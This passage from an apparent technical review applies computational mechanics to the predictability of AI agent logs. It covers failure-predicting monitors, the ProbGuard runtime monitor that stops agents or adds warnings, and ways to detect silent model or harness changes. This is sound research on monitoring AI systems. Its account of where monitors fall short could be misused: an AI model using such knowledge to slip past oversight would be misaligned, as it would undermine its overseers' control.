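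Cho and colleagues compared their method with Alergia, a 1994 algorithm that is closer to epsilon-machine reconstruction. Alergia starts from the same tree but merges states only if a statistical test finds their continuations compatible. It returned 35 states for SWE-agent and 149 for WebArena, a set of web tasks, while their method returned 25 for each. The extra states could reflect real memory or false splits. Log loss on new runs would help to decide which, but their log-loss comparison doesn't include Alergia.

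CSSR could be run on the same public data. The SWE-agent data contains roughly 110,000 steps in 24 categories, about enough to test histories two activities long.

### How much of the predictability belongs to the model

Some of the predictability in these logs comes from the harness, the software around the model, which enforces the order of certain steps. In the customer-service logs, a tool's reply always follows a request for order details, and the user always speaks after the agent sends a message. Any model would therefore appear equally predictable at those steps.

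Including the replies in the average can greatly understate the uncertainty in the agent's actions. If the replies that make up half of the SWE-agent log are perfectly predictable, all the uncertainty comes from the other half, and an average of 0.69 bits per entry means about 1.4 bits per action. An operator who wants to know how predictable the agent is should average the log loss over the agent's own actions only.

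Cho and colleagues make the stronger claim that the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the model does. Their evidence comes from tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tests for airlines, shops and telecoms. Four models from early 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) attempted the same tasks with the same tools. One machine built from all four models' runs replays each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000.

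Replay fitness is the share of steps in a run that the machine allows. A perfect score is expected here because the machine was built from runs by all four models. A fairer test is to build a machine from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. Fitness is then 0.962 for the airline tasks, 0.972 for the shop tasks and 0.990 for the telecoms tasks, so the models do use nearly the same transitions.

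But fitness doesn't measure how probable each transition is. One of the comparison methods produced a single-state machine that accepts every run, and its fitness was also perfect. Cho and colleagues' machines are much stricter, since they reject at least 99.9% of shuffled runs. Still, a single forbidden pair is enough to reject a whole run, and a run containing only the usual pairs will pass.

Suppose two agents choose at each step between calling another tool and answering the user. The first calls a tool with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.5. The same machine replays both agents' logs perfectly, but the entropy rate h_μ is 0.08 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second. Cho and colleagues write that the four models differ "only in transition probabilities", but those probabilities determine how predictable a model is.

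A better comparison would use one model's probabilities to forecast another model's actions. If the models share the same states, and p and q are the first and second model's probabilities, the extra log loss from using q to forecast the first model is

Σ π_i Σ p(a | i) log₂ [p(a | i) / q(a | i)],

where the inner sum is over activities a and π_i is the share of time the first model spends in state i. If the first model always calls a tool with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6, the extra loss is 0.33 bits, although replay fitness would show no difference. The tau2-bench logs contain what this calculation needs, but Cho and colleagues do not report it.

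The evidence also doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model. Showing that would require changing the tools while keeping the model the same. Fitness fell to between 0 and 0.51 when runs from one dataset were replayed on machines built from another, but the datasets use different names for activities, so a low score was likely whatever the agents did.

### Predicting failure is a different task

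Cho and colleagues also used their machines to predict which runs would fail. They measured the predictions' accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On new runs, the AUROC was 0.94 for the telecom tasks, 0.90 for WebArena, 0.80 for SWE-agent and 0.70 for SWE-smith.

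The classifier behind these scores also received the length of messages and the error rate in each state, so the scores do not come from the machines alone. On the telecom tasks, a small neural network reached 0.962 in cross-validation from activity counts, run length and entropy, and 0.969 from the machine's features. The machine is convenient for finding where a run goes wrong, but most of the warning signs can be detected without it.

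The results for early warnings are weaker. A monitor for SWE-agent raised an alarm 32% of the way through a run on average, and 86% of the runs it flagged failed. But 84% of all runs in that dataset fail, so flagging runs at random would be right almost as often. Using the monitor's features to rank runs a quarter of the way through gave an AUROC of 0.66.

Successful and failed runs are almost equally predictable. Given the last three activities, the uncertainty about the next one differs by at most 0.07 bits between the two groups. Many failed SWE-agent runs are stuck in a loop of edits, which makes them easy to predict, so reports should not present a low h_μ as evidence that a system is reliable.

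### ProbGuard: the probability of an unsafe state

If the concern is a particular kind of accident, estimating its probability directly may be better. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with states that an engineer defines in advance. For a household robot, the engineer might record whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and how long it has been away. ProbGuard counts transitions between these states in past runs and calculates the probability that the robot will reach an unsafe one. If this probability rises above a threshold, ProbGuard stops the robot or adds a warning to its prompt.

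The language-model test used GPT-4o-mini in a household simulator. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs became unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. A monitor that stopped the agent at a threshold of 0.9 reduced unsafe runs to 2.6% and completed tasks to 10.4%. Completed tasks therefore fell by 49 percentage points, while unsafe runs fell by 38. Warnings worked better, with 14.1% of runs unsafe and 47.7% completed.

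A second test used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard gave up to 15.8 seconds' warning of a violation and raised no false alarms in the safe scenarios. Its longest warning, 38.7 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold it also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario.

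Both tests used only 30 runs to learn each model. Wang and colleagues calculated that a formal guarantee would need at least 530 runs for the household tasks and 185 for driving. Even with enough runs, the guarantee assumes that the engineer's states record everything about the past that affects the risk. If the risk depends on whether the robot has already ignored a warning, and no state records this, more data will not correct the estimate.

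Cho and colleagues tested their own version of ProbGuard on five of their datasets, where its AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.72 were below the 0.70 to 0.94 of their own method. But they had no engineer's definitions of unsafe states for these tasks, so they used activities as states. The comparison shows that ProbGuard needs those definitions, but it is weaker evidence of how well ProbGuard works with them.

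### TraceToChain: testing whether the states are enough

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a method for estimating how reliable an agent is from its logs. It groups similar steps into states automatically and adds two final states, success and failure. The probability of eventual success is

s (I − Q)⁻¹ r,

where Q contains the transition probabilities between the intermediate states, I is the identity matrix, r contains the probability of moving directly to success from each of them, and s marks the starting state.

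Suppose an agent has one intermediate state. At each step it keeps working with probability 0.80, succeeds with probability 0.15 and fails with probability 0.05. Its chance of eventual success is 0.15 / (1 − 0.80) = 75%, and its chance of success within five steps is 50%. Swapping the probabilities of success and failure lowers the chance of eventual success to 25% but leaves the uncertainty about the next step at 0.88 bits.

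TraceToChain checks the fitted model in two ways. The first check compares the predicted and observed distributions of the time to success. The second compares a model that uses only the last state with one that uses the last two, to determine whether the second model fits sufficiently better. It uses the Akaike Information Criterion, which works like the Bayesian criterion described earlier but penalizes extra parameters less in all but the shortest records.

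In 15 simulated datasets where the next step depended on the last two states, the first check accepted the simpler model every time, while the second rejected it every time. A model can therefore predict when runs will succeed but leave out earlier states that affect the next step. Applying the second check to Cho and colleagues' machines would be a simple way to test whether the last activity is enough to predict the next one in each dataset.

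The main validation of TraceToChain used simulated logs in the style of seven agent frameworks. For each framework, the method learned from 200 runs and predicted the results of another 200. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by any given step was never off by more than 0.053. But a Markov chain generated every run, so the test shows only that TraceToChain can recover such a chain when one exists. It has not yet been validated on real agents' step-by-step logs.

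*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also gives a test for hidden differences between runs. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success R, the probability that k attempts all succeed is R^k. Suppose instead that half of the tasks are always solved and half never are. The average success rate R is then 0.5, but two attempts at the same task both succeed half the time, not the quarter of the time that R^2 predicts. Such a gap suggests that the log mixes several processes and that a single machine fitted to all the runs would describe none of them well.

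### Belief states inside transformers

Most work that applies computational mechanics to AI examines the inside of a model, not its outputs. It concerns belief states, the probabilities that an ideal forecaster gives to each hidden state of a process. Suppose a system is equally likely to be in a strict mode, where it refuses 60% of requests, or a lenient mode, where it refuses 20%. After one refusal, the probability that it was in the strict mode is

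(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

Two histories that lead to the same belief also give the same forecasts, which connects belief states to causal states.

In 2024, Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers to predict symbols from processes whose hidden states they knew. They found that a linear map could recover the ideal forecaster's beliefs from the transformer's internal activity. For one process, the recovered beliefs formed the fractal pattern that the theory predicts. In episode *36* of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2024) interviewed Shai and Riechers about this work and its possible uses in AI safety.

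Later work extends the idea to modular systems and to agents. Boyd and colleagues show how to divide a modular system's belief state into smaller beliefs, one for each module, which could make a model's internal activity easier to interpret. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests a language-model agent in a text environment controlled by a hidden automaton. Before the model had any training on the task, a classifier could already recover part of the automaton's state from the model's activity over short spans. After the model was trained with rewards, the classifier did about as well as before. The agent had learned the local task but not the running count that the automaton keeps.

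These experiments don't measure how predictable a deployed system is. They require access to the model's internal activity and a process whose hidden states the experimenter already knows. They show what a model has inferred about its input, which could suggest which states to look for in a log but doesn't determine how the model chooses its output. For example, a transformer that has learned how often a biased coin lands heads can sample from that estimate, which gives varied outputs, or always output the more likely side, which gives an h_μ of 0.

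## Systems that no small machine describes exactly

The machines in the earlier worked examples all have finitely many causal states. But a mechanism with only two hidden states can need infinitely many, because someone who sees only its outputs may never be sure which hidden state it is in. The best forecast then depends on the probability of each hidden state given the output history, and those probabilities can be different after every history.

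### Two hidden states, infinitely many causal states

Suppose an agent has two internal modes, sound and faulty. In the sound mode, every step succeeds, and after each step the agent becomes faulty with probability 1/2. In the faulty mode, each step succeeds with probability 1/2. A success leaves the agent faulty, while a failure triggers a restart that makes it sound again. The log records only "success" or "failure". The mechanism is not unifilar, because a success in the sound mode can lead to either mode. *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) analyses this source in abstract form.

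Let b be the probability, given the log so far, that the agent is faulty. After a failure b is 0, because the agent has just restarted. After a success, Bayes' rule gives

new b = (1/2) / (1 − b/2) = 1 / (2 − b).

The numerator is the probability that the step succeeds and leaves the agent faulty, which is 1/2 from either mode. The denominator is the probability that the step succeeds. Starting from b = 0, repeated successes raise b to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The next step fails with probability b/2.

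| Successes since the last failure | Probability of being faulty | Probability that the next step fails | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| n | n/(n + 1) | n/(2n + 2) | (n + 1)/2^(n+2) |

The table has infinitely many rows, and each gives a different forecast, so there are infinitely many causal states. C_μ is still finite, at 2.71 bits, because long runs of successes are rare. The entropy rate h_μ is 0.678 bits. E is only 0.147 bits, according to Crutchfield and Feldman, who studied an equivalent source.

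Applying the usual formula for h_μ to the two hidden modes gives the wrong answer. The agent spends half its time in each mode, and the next symbol is certain in the sound mode and a fair coin toss in the faulty one, so the formula gives 0.5 bits. That would be an observer's uncertainty if they could see the mode, but with only the log it is 0.678 bits.

### When C_μ is infinite

In this example each failure reveals the mode, so the observer can forget everything that happened before it. Many systems have no such output. One is the earlier system that refuses 60% of requests in its strict mode and 20% in its lenient mode. Suppose that it switches modes with probability 0.1 after each reply, and that both modes are equally likely at first. The probability that it refuses the next request is 41.2% after a refusal and then an answer, but 44.3% after an answer and then a refusal. The order matters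 because the system may have switched modes in between, and no reply reveals which mode it is in. The possible forecasts fill a continuous range and no single forecast occurs with positive probability, so C_μ is infinite.

Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, argue that this is the usual case for hidden mechanisms that are not unifilar. In place of C_μ they use the statistical complexity dimension, d_μ, which measures how fast C_μ diverges. Suppose we divide the range of beliefs about the hidden state into cells of width ε and treat each cell as one state. The entropy of these states grows as

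C_μ(ε) ≈ d_μ log₂(1/ε) + constant

as the cells shrink. If d_μ is 1, halving the width of the cells adds one bit to C_μ, and if d_μ is 0.5 it adds half a bit. If the mechanism has n hidden states, d_μ is at most n − 1, because n − 1 probabilities are enough to describe a belief about n states.

For two hidden states, Jurgens and Crutchfield derive

d_μ = (h_μ − h_a) / |λ|.

Here λ measures, in bits per symbol, how quickly two slightly different beliefs approach each other as the same symbols arrive. The ambiguity rate, h_a, is the uncertainty that remains about the previous belief and the last symbol when the current belief is known. New symbols create new beliefs at the rate h_μ, and beliefs merge at the rate h_a. The two rates are equal for the agent that restarts after each failure, so d_μ is 0.

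One test source has two hidden states and three symbols. At one parameter setting, all three symbols are equally likely in both states, so the output is like rolls of a fair three-sided die and the statistical complexity C_μ is 0. At nearby settings, the entropy rate h_μ hardly changes, but the statistical complexity dimension d_μ is close to 1 and C_μ is infinite. Grassberger complained that C_μ can jump by a whole bit, but here it jumps from 0 to infinity.

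Infinitely many beliefs about a source's hidden state imply infinitely many causal states only if they lead to infinitely many different forecasts. With another of Jurgens and Crutchfield's sources, an observer can arrive at infinitely many beliefs, but they all lead to the same forecast, a fair coin toss, so the source has only one causal state.

### What a finite reconstruction returns

A reconstruction from a finite log always has finitely many states. For the agent that restarts, the last L symbols show how many successes have followed the last failure only if that failure is among them. The results below use exact probabilities.

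| L | States | Apparent h_μ (bits) | Apparent C_μ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8113 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6887 | 0.811 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6800 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6784 | 1.977 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.6780 | 2.281 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.6779 | 2.464 |
| No limit | Infinitely many | 0.6779 | 2.711 |

With two symbols of history, the estimate of h_μ is already within 0.3% of its true value, but the estimate of C_μ is little more than half its true value. As the history lengthens, the estimate of C_μ eventually levels off for this system, but it would keep rising without limit for the system with strict and lenient modes.

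The length of the log, N, also limits the number of states, because later states differ less and occur less often. At a significance level of 0.01, a test needs about 1,800 symbols for an even chance of separating the state after one success from the state after two. It needs about 200,000 symbols to separate the states after four and five successes, and about 46 million for those after nine and ten. Two analysts using logs of different lengths from the same unchanging agent would therefore report different machines.

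An analyst can check for this by running the reconstruction on a quarter, half and all of the log, and with several values of L. If C_μ rises each time while the log loss on new data barely improves, the value of C_μ mostly reflects the amount of data. False splits are a less likely cause of the rise when L and α stay the same and each history occurs often enough to test. A change in the system's behaviour partway through the log could also cause it.

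The extra states are real, but a forecaster rarely needs them. Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, look for the best small model directly, by choosing states that minimise

I[past; states] + β I[past; future | states].

The first term is the information about the past that the states retain, and the second is the predictive information they miss. The analyst chooses β, which sets how heavily missed information counts. When tested on the same source as the agent above, with histories of five symbols, the method returned six states at a very high β, as in the table. The best four-state model kept 99.5% of the predictive information, the best three-state model 98% and the best two-state model 91%. For an AI system's log, a small model with a stated loss of predictive information would be more useful than a large one whose size depends on the length of the record.

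### Why h_μ can still be estimated

Let h(L) be the uncertainty about the next symbol when only the last L symbols are known. (Crutchfield and Feldman count the symbol being forecast as part of the block, so their h_μ(L) is h(L − 1) here.) Their formula for the excess entropy becomes

E = [h(0) − h_μ] + [h(1) − h_μ] + [h(2) − h_μ] + …

No term is negative, and no term is larger than the one before it, because a longer history can't make the best forecast worse. The first L + 1 terms are therefore each at least h(L) − h_μ, and together they can't exceed E. It follows that

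h(L) − h_μ ≤ E / (L + 1),

which is slightly less than E/L. The bound does not mention causal states, so it holds even if there are infinitely many, provided that E is finite.

For a mechanism with n hidden states, E is at most log₂ n, because the past can affect the future only through the current hidden state. The system with strict and lenient modes has an infinite C_μ, but its E is at most 1 bit.

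Using the bound to guarantee a small error can still require a great deal of data. If E is 2 bits, keeping the error below 0.1 bits takes a history of about 20 symbols. The table of counts then has 2²¹ cells (about two million) with two categories, and about 2 × 10¹⁶ with six.

Many processes converge much faster than the bound requires. For the agent that restarts, the bound at L = 5 is 0.025 bits, but the actual excess is about 0.00005 bits.

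Someone who can guess the hidden mechanism can fit a hidden Markov model with a few states instead of counting long histories. They then update the probabilities of the model's states after every symbol in the log and average the uncertainty of its forecasts. Jurgens and Crutchfield calculate h_μ this way for mechanisms they know exactly. With a fitted model, the accuracy of the result depends on the guess, so log loss on new data remains the safer figure to report.

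### Prediction from a short memory

In *Prediction with a Short Memory*, Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) prove a similar bound that does not require a stationary process. If the past and the future share I bits of information, the best forecaster that sees only the last L symbols has an average log loss at most I/L bits above that of one that sees the whole past.

The paper's explanation is that when the short-memory forecaster does much worse than the full history would allow, the next symbol must reveal something about the forgotten past. That symbol is now inside the window, so it improves the next forecasts. There are only I bits to learn, so the bad forecasts can't continue for long.

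A mechanism with n hidden states therefore needs a window of at most log₂ n / ε symbols for an average error of ε bits, however long its dependencies last. Sharan and colleagues prove that, for some mechanisms, no forecaster can reach that accuracy with a window shorter than a fixed fraction of log n / ε.

They also show that, for some families of sources with large alphabets, any algorithm that runs in a reasonable time needs roughly as much data as counting every window does. For k categories, counting takes a number of observations that grows as k to a power proportional to log n / ε. In principle, a number that grows only as n² + nk contains enough information, because a hidden Markov model has about that many parameters. The proof assumes that a certain class of constraint-satisfaction problems is hard, which is widely believed but unproven. If the assumption holds, no fast method can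 always work on short logs, but a method such as CSSR may still do well on a particular agent because the result concerns the worst case.

All these bounds apply to the average over many steps, which can obscure a large error at the step that matters most. Suppose a user tells an agent at the start of a 10,000-step session whether to delete a database at the end, and nothing in between depends on the answer. A forecaster who sees only the last 20 steps can predict the deletion no better than a coin toss, but this raises the average log loss by only 0.0001 bits per step. Sharan and colleagues make the same point about language and suggest scoring forecasts at selected steps. For an AI system, these could be deletions, payments and refusals.

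### How far back language-model output depends on its past

The best measurements of long memory are of text written by people, and were made using language models. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured four models' log loss on the next token of real text as the visible context grew. The loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters on web pages, but seemed to level off on poems.

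*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) extended this to books and scientific documents of about 131,000 tokens. It estimated how much information a stretch of text carries about the next stretch of equal length. This information grew as a power of the length, with exponents of 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents, and showed no sign of levelling off. If the growth continued forever, E would be infinite and the E/L bound would not apply. The paper also estimated that the excess h(L) − h_μ for these texts shrinks roughly as L to a power between −0.27 and −0.38. Halving the excess would then take 6 to 13 times as much context, compared with twice as much if it shrank as 1/L. Computer code and formal proofs did not follow a single power law, so the pattern may not hold for an agent's tool calls.

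Such a slow decline could occur because each word depends directly on words thousands of characters earlier, or because every document has a fixed hidden property, such as its subject or style, which the reader identifies more precisely as the text goes on. Scheibner and colleagues discuss both explanations, and *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) develops a version of the second, in which the reader gradually learns the grammar behind the text. An AI agent's session also has a fixed hidden property, the user's task. A log of many sessions could therefore make the agent appear to have a long memory even if it remembered little.

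Text written by models is less well studied, and the results do not agree on a single memory length:

- Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, compared over 240,000 articles by three models with human articles. They estimated the Hurst exponent, which is higher when dependence persists for longer. It was higher for the models' text, and for models trained to follow instructions it was highest at temperatures below 1. But they cut every article to 400 tokens, so the result says nothing about longer spans.
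- *Scale-Dependent Semantic Dynamics Revealed by Allan Deviation* (2026) follows how meaning shifts from sentence to sentence. Model-written text departed from its initial pattern after fewer sentences than human text did, which the study attributes to models running out of distinct ideas.
- Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, studied 100 long stories from each of four GPT models. The stories from GPT-5 averaged about 600,000 characters. She measured how quickly the variety of character sequences grows with their length. The growth exponents rose from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and those of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were well above those of human novels, which suggests that the newer models reuse earlier phrasing less.

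Tanaka-Ishii's exponents are not comparable with those of Lufkin and colleagues, because she fitted the total growth in variety without separating the part that comes from h_μ. Her results therefore do not show whether E is finite for model output. None of these studies sorted outputs into categories such as tool calls or refusals. The closest evidence for such categories comes from the coding agents' logs that Cho and colleagues studied, where memory also seemed to extend well beyond the last activity.

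If a model reads at most K tokens and stores nothing elsewhere, its next token depends only on the last K, so E is finite. But with 1,000 tokens of context and a vocabulary of 100,000, this guarantees only that E is at most about 16,600 bits. The bound does not cover agents that keep notes in files, because they can carry information beyond the last K tokens.

Sorting a model's output into categories can produce a record with infinitely many causal states, even if the model has a short context. The log contains only the categories, so the tokens act as the hidden state, as in the problem at the start of this section.

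C_μ should therefore not be treated as a fixed property of a model, like its number of parameters, because its estimated value depends on the categories, L, N, the users' tasks and the temperature. An analyst comparing two models should keep all of these the same for both and report the whole curve of C_μ against L and N, since two curves that are still rising may cross.

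## Behaviour that changes during the record

If the statistical complexity C_μ keeps rising as the log grows, the system may have many causal states, or it may have changed partway through. Epsilon-machines describe stationary, ergodic processes, and a deployed system's behaviour is often neither stationary nor ergodic. If one part of the log differs from another, the reconstruction adds states to account for the difference, and these extra states look like memory.

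### Updates, drift, pooling and adaptation

A model update breaks stationarity at a single moment.

Slow drift also breaks stationarity, but it leaves no obvious place to cut the log. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the right output for a given input changes. If a coding agent's users bring harder tasks every month, its outputs will drift even if the agent doesn't change.

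Pooling different users or sessions breaks ergodicity. If an assistant refuses 5% of requests from a school and 40% of requests from a chemicals company, the school's log never shows the company's refusal rate.

A system can also adapt to its own history. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives a simple example, in which output quality falls as the prompt gets longer. The epsilon-machine should include the effect of past events as ordinary memory if it fades, but the log can be misleading if the effect never fades. Suppose an agent keeps notes on its answers and, after y yeses in n answers, says "yes" with probability (y + 1)/(n + 2). Each copy of the agent settles on its own long-run rate, and every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The resulting logs have exactly the same probabilities as logs from memoryless agents that were each given a fixed rate, chosen uniformly at random, when installed.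 The two designs therefore can't be distinguished from their outputs alone, however many are collected. They can be distinguished by deleting the notes, because only the adapting agent will then return to a rate of one half.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, an interface that other programs can call. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine publish a list of which dated version each general name currently stands for. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

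Providers may also change a system without announcing it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no provider confirmed a specific change. It can also detect a single step of extra training, so some of these changes may have had no visible effect on refusals or tool calls.

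The software around a model can change while the model stays the same. In spring 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, that reduced its quality:

| Change | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
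| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

A log from 4 March to 20 April could therefore cover five configurations, including a few days with none of the three changes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the model weights did not change, so a log that recorded only the model version would not have shown any of these changes. Each change also affected different users. Anthropic found the first reports "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback", and its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

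The deletion of earlier reasoning was a bug. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the software should have deleted the reasoning once, when the user returned after a pause, but kept deleting it for the rest of the session. The agent's behaviour therefore depended on that pause, which a log without timestamps would not show.

Different versions of a system can also run at the same time. Willison (2025) reports a bug that degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September 2025. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of an API's requests. Splitting a log by date would not separate the affected requests from the others.

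### One change worked in full

Suppose a system answers "yes" or "no" independently each time. It says "yes" with probability 0.9 in the first half of the log and 0.1 in the second half. Within each half, every history gives the same forecast, so C_μ is 0 and h_μ is 0.469 bits.

An analyst who doesn't know about the change reconstructs one machine from the whole log. Half of all answers are "yes", but nine-tenths of the yeses come from the first half. The probability that another "yes" follows a "yes" is therefore

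0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

After a "no", the probability of a "yes" is 0.18. With L = 1, there are two equally common states, so C_μ is 1 bit and h_μ is 0.680 bits.

With L = 2, two yeses in a row are 81 times as likely in the first half as in the second, which raises the forecast of "yes" to 0.890. Two noes lower it to 0.110. One of each is equally likely in either half, so the forecast is 0.5. The three forecasts apply 41%, 41% and 18% of the time, which gives a C_μ of 1.50 bits and an h_μ of 0.589 bits.

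| L | Distinct forecasts | h_μ (bits) | C_μ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.680 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.589 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.529 | 1.84 |
| No limit | 2 | 0.469 | 1.00 |

With an unlimited history, the share of yeses shows for certain which half the forecaster is in. C_μ is then 1 bit, which records only the current half, and h_μ returns to its value within each half. At finite L, the table groups histories by their forecasts alone, so CSSR would return more states. At L = 2, for example, "no, yes" and "yes, no" give the same forecast, but a further "yes" turns the first into "yes, yes" and the second into "no, yes". The unifilarity step therefore separates them, and C_μ rises to 1.68 bits.

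A significant test result doesn't establish that a system has memory, because a change in its behaviour can also produce a pattern in the log. In a log of 1,000 answers from a system that has no memory but behaves differently in each half, the χ² statistic for whether each answer depends on the previous one is about 410, far above the threshold of 6.63. A test against shuffled surrogates would also give a significant result, because shuffling the whole log removes the difference between the halves along with any real memory.

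Gradual drift gives a similar result. If the probability of "yes" falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 over the log, C_μ at L = 1 is again 1 bit. The estimated h_μ is 0.967 bits, compared with an average of 0.834 bits for someone who always knows the current probability. A C_μ of 1 bit therefore doesn't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

A change can also hide memory. Suppose a system repeats its last answer with probability 0.9 in the first half of the log and switches with probability 0.9 in the second. Each half has a C_μ of 1 bit and an h_μ of 0.469 bits. At L = 1, the combined log looks like tosses of a fair coin, with a C_μ of 0 and an h_μ of 1 bit.

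With exact probabilities and the same L, h_μ for the combined log is never lower than the average h_μ of its parts, so any error from combining them makes the system look less predictable. This is because telling a forecaster which part of the log it is in can't make its forecasts worse on average.

### What a pool of different machines looks like

Crutchfield (2025), in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, works out the epsilon-machine for a source that picks one of several different processes at random and then runs it forever. If π_i is the probability of picking process i, and C_i is that process's own statistical complexity, then

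C_μ = −Σ π_i log₂ π_i + Σ π_i C_i.

The first term is the uncertainty about which process is running, and the second is the average complexity of the processes. The pool's h_μ is the average of their entropy rates. Suppose a log pools records from 50 customers in equal proportion, and a memoryless system refuses each customer's requests at a different fixed rate. The pool's C_μ is then log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, even though the system has no memory.

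In the pool's machine, the states of each process form a closed group that the source never leaves. A forecaster starts outside these groups and passes through transient states while it works out which process is running. It may never finish, even when the processes are simple. Crutchfield mixes a process that always produces 1 with a fair coin. A 0 shows that the source is the coin, but after k 1s the probability that it is the coin is 1/(2^k + 1), which never reaches zero. The pool's machine therefore has infinitely many transient states, even though each process needs only one state on its own.

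Pooling can also make memory look longer. The last symbol is enough to forecast the Golden Mean process, which has no two 0s in a row, or its mirror image, which has no two 1s in a row. If the source might be either, an alternating run of 0s and 1s of any length fits both, so the best forecast can depend on a 00 or 11 arbitrarily far back.

The transient states don't count towards C_μ, because the forecaster almost never visits them in the long run. Crutchfield considers this a serious omission, since they contain most of the pool's structure. If an AI system's sessions last 20 steps, they may be too short to reach the long run, because a session can end before a forecaster has worked out what kind of session it is.

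### Session controls in the fast radio burst study

The same question applies to the memory that *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* found in two of its three sources, because Kimpson and O'Leary had joined separate observing sessions end to end, 39 for FRB 20121102A and four for FRB 20201124A. They ran several controls to find out whether the memory lay within the sessions or between them. The values below are for four categories.

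| Control | FRB 20121102A | FRB 20201124A |
|---|---|---|
| C_μ with sessions joined | 1.116 | 0.986 |
| C_μ when no history crosses a session boundary | 0 | 0.985 |
| C_μ with categories set separately in each session | 0.955 | 0 |
| C_μ of the longest session alone | 0.598 | 0 |
| p-value when only the order of sessions is shuffled | 0.020 | 0.376 |

The apparent memory in FRB 20201124A comes from differences between sessions. Bursts came faster in some sessions than in others, so short waiting times tended to follow short ones. The memory disappeared when each session had its own definition of "short", and the longest session, with 541 waiting times, showed no memory. When Kimpson and O'Leary shuffled the waiting times within each session, C_μ still averaged 0.45 bits, and the real value was not significantly higher.

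FRB 20121102A lost about one bit of apparent memory when histories could not cross session boundaries. Only one of 100 random orderings of the sessions gave a C_μ as high as the real ordering did, so the order of the sessions seems to matter. Kimpson and O'Leary conclude that this source's memory also lies between sessions.

That conclusion is plausible, but the drop to 0 is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Histories that cross a boundary make up as much as 12% of this source's data, and the random deletions described earlier showed that its C_μ is fragile. Removing an equal number of histories at random would show how much of the drop comes from the boundaries. There may also be some memory within sessions. The longest session gave 0.598 bits, but it has only 121 waiting times, fewer than the 200 or so that Kimpson and O'Leary consider necessary.

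Even a clear result would not establish that a source has two or more internal states. Kimpson and O'Leary point out that a source with a single burst rate that drifts steadily would give the same C_μ if the sessions happened to sample it at a few distinct rates.

### Checking a log for change

The first step is to split the log by version, session and date. Release notes supply some of the dates, and regular tests with a fixed set of requests can supply others. Because the requests stay the same, a change in the users can't affect the result. *RADE* (2026) proposes the statistic

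D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where g_t(x) is the type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal, that version t gives to request x.

D needs a baseline when a system's outputs are random. If a system outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" otherwise, two of its answers to the same request will differ 18% of the time. If that probability changes to 0.1, its new answers will differ from its earlier ones 82% of the time. But if the original probability is 0.5, D is 0.5 whatever the new probability is. Sending each request many times and comparing the frequencies of the outcomes avoids this problem. *RADE* also warns that D misses changes in an answer's content when its type stays the same.

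For more frequent monitoring, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the model's most likely output. Even a small change to the model can break the tie. The method needs only the output tokens and costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods. Dating model changes this way is better than looking for a shift in the log itself, because a search through enough possible dates will often find one that looks significant by chance.

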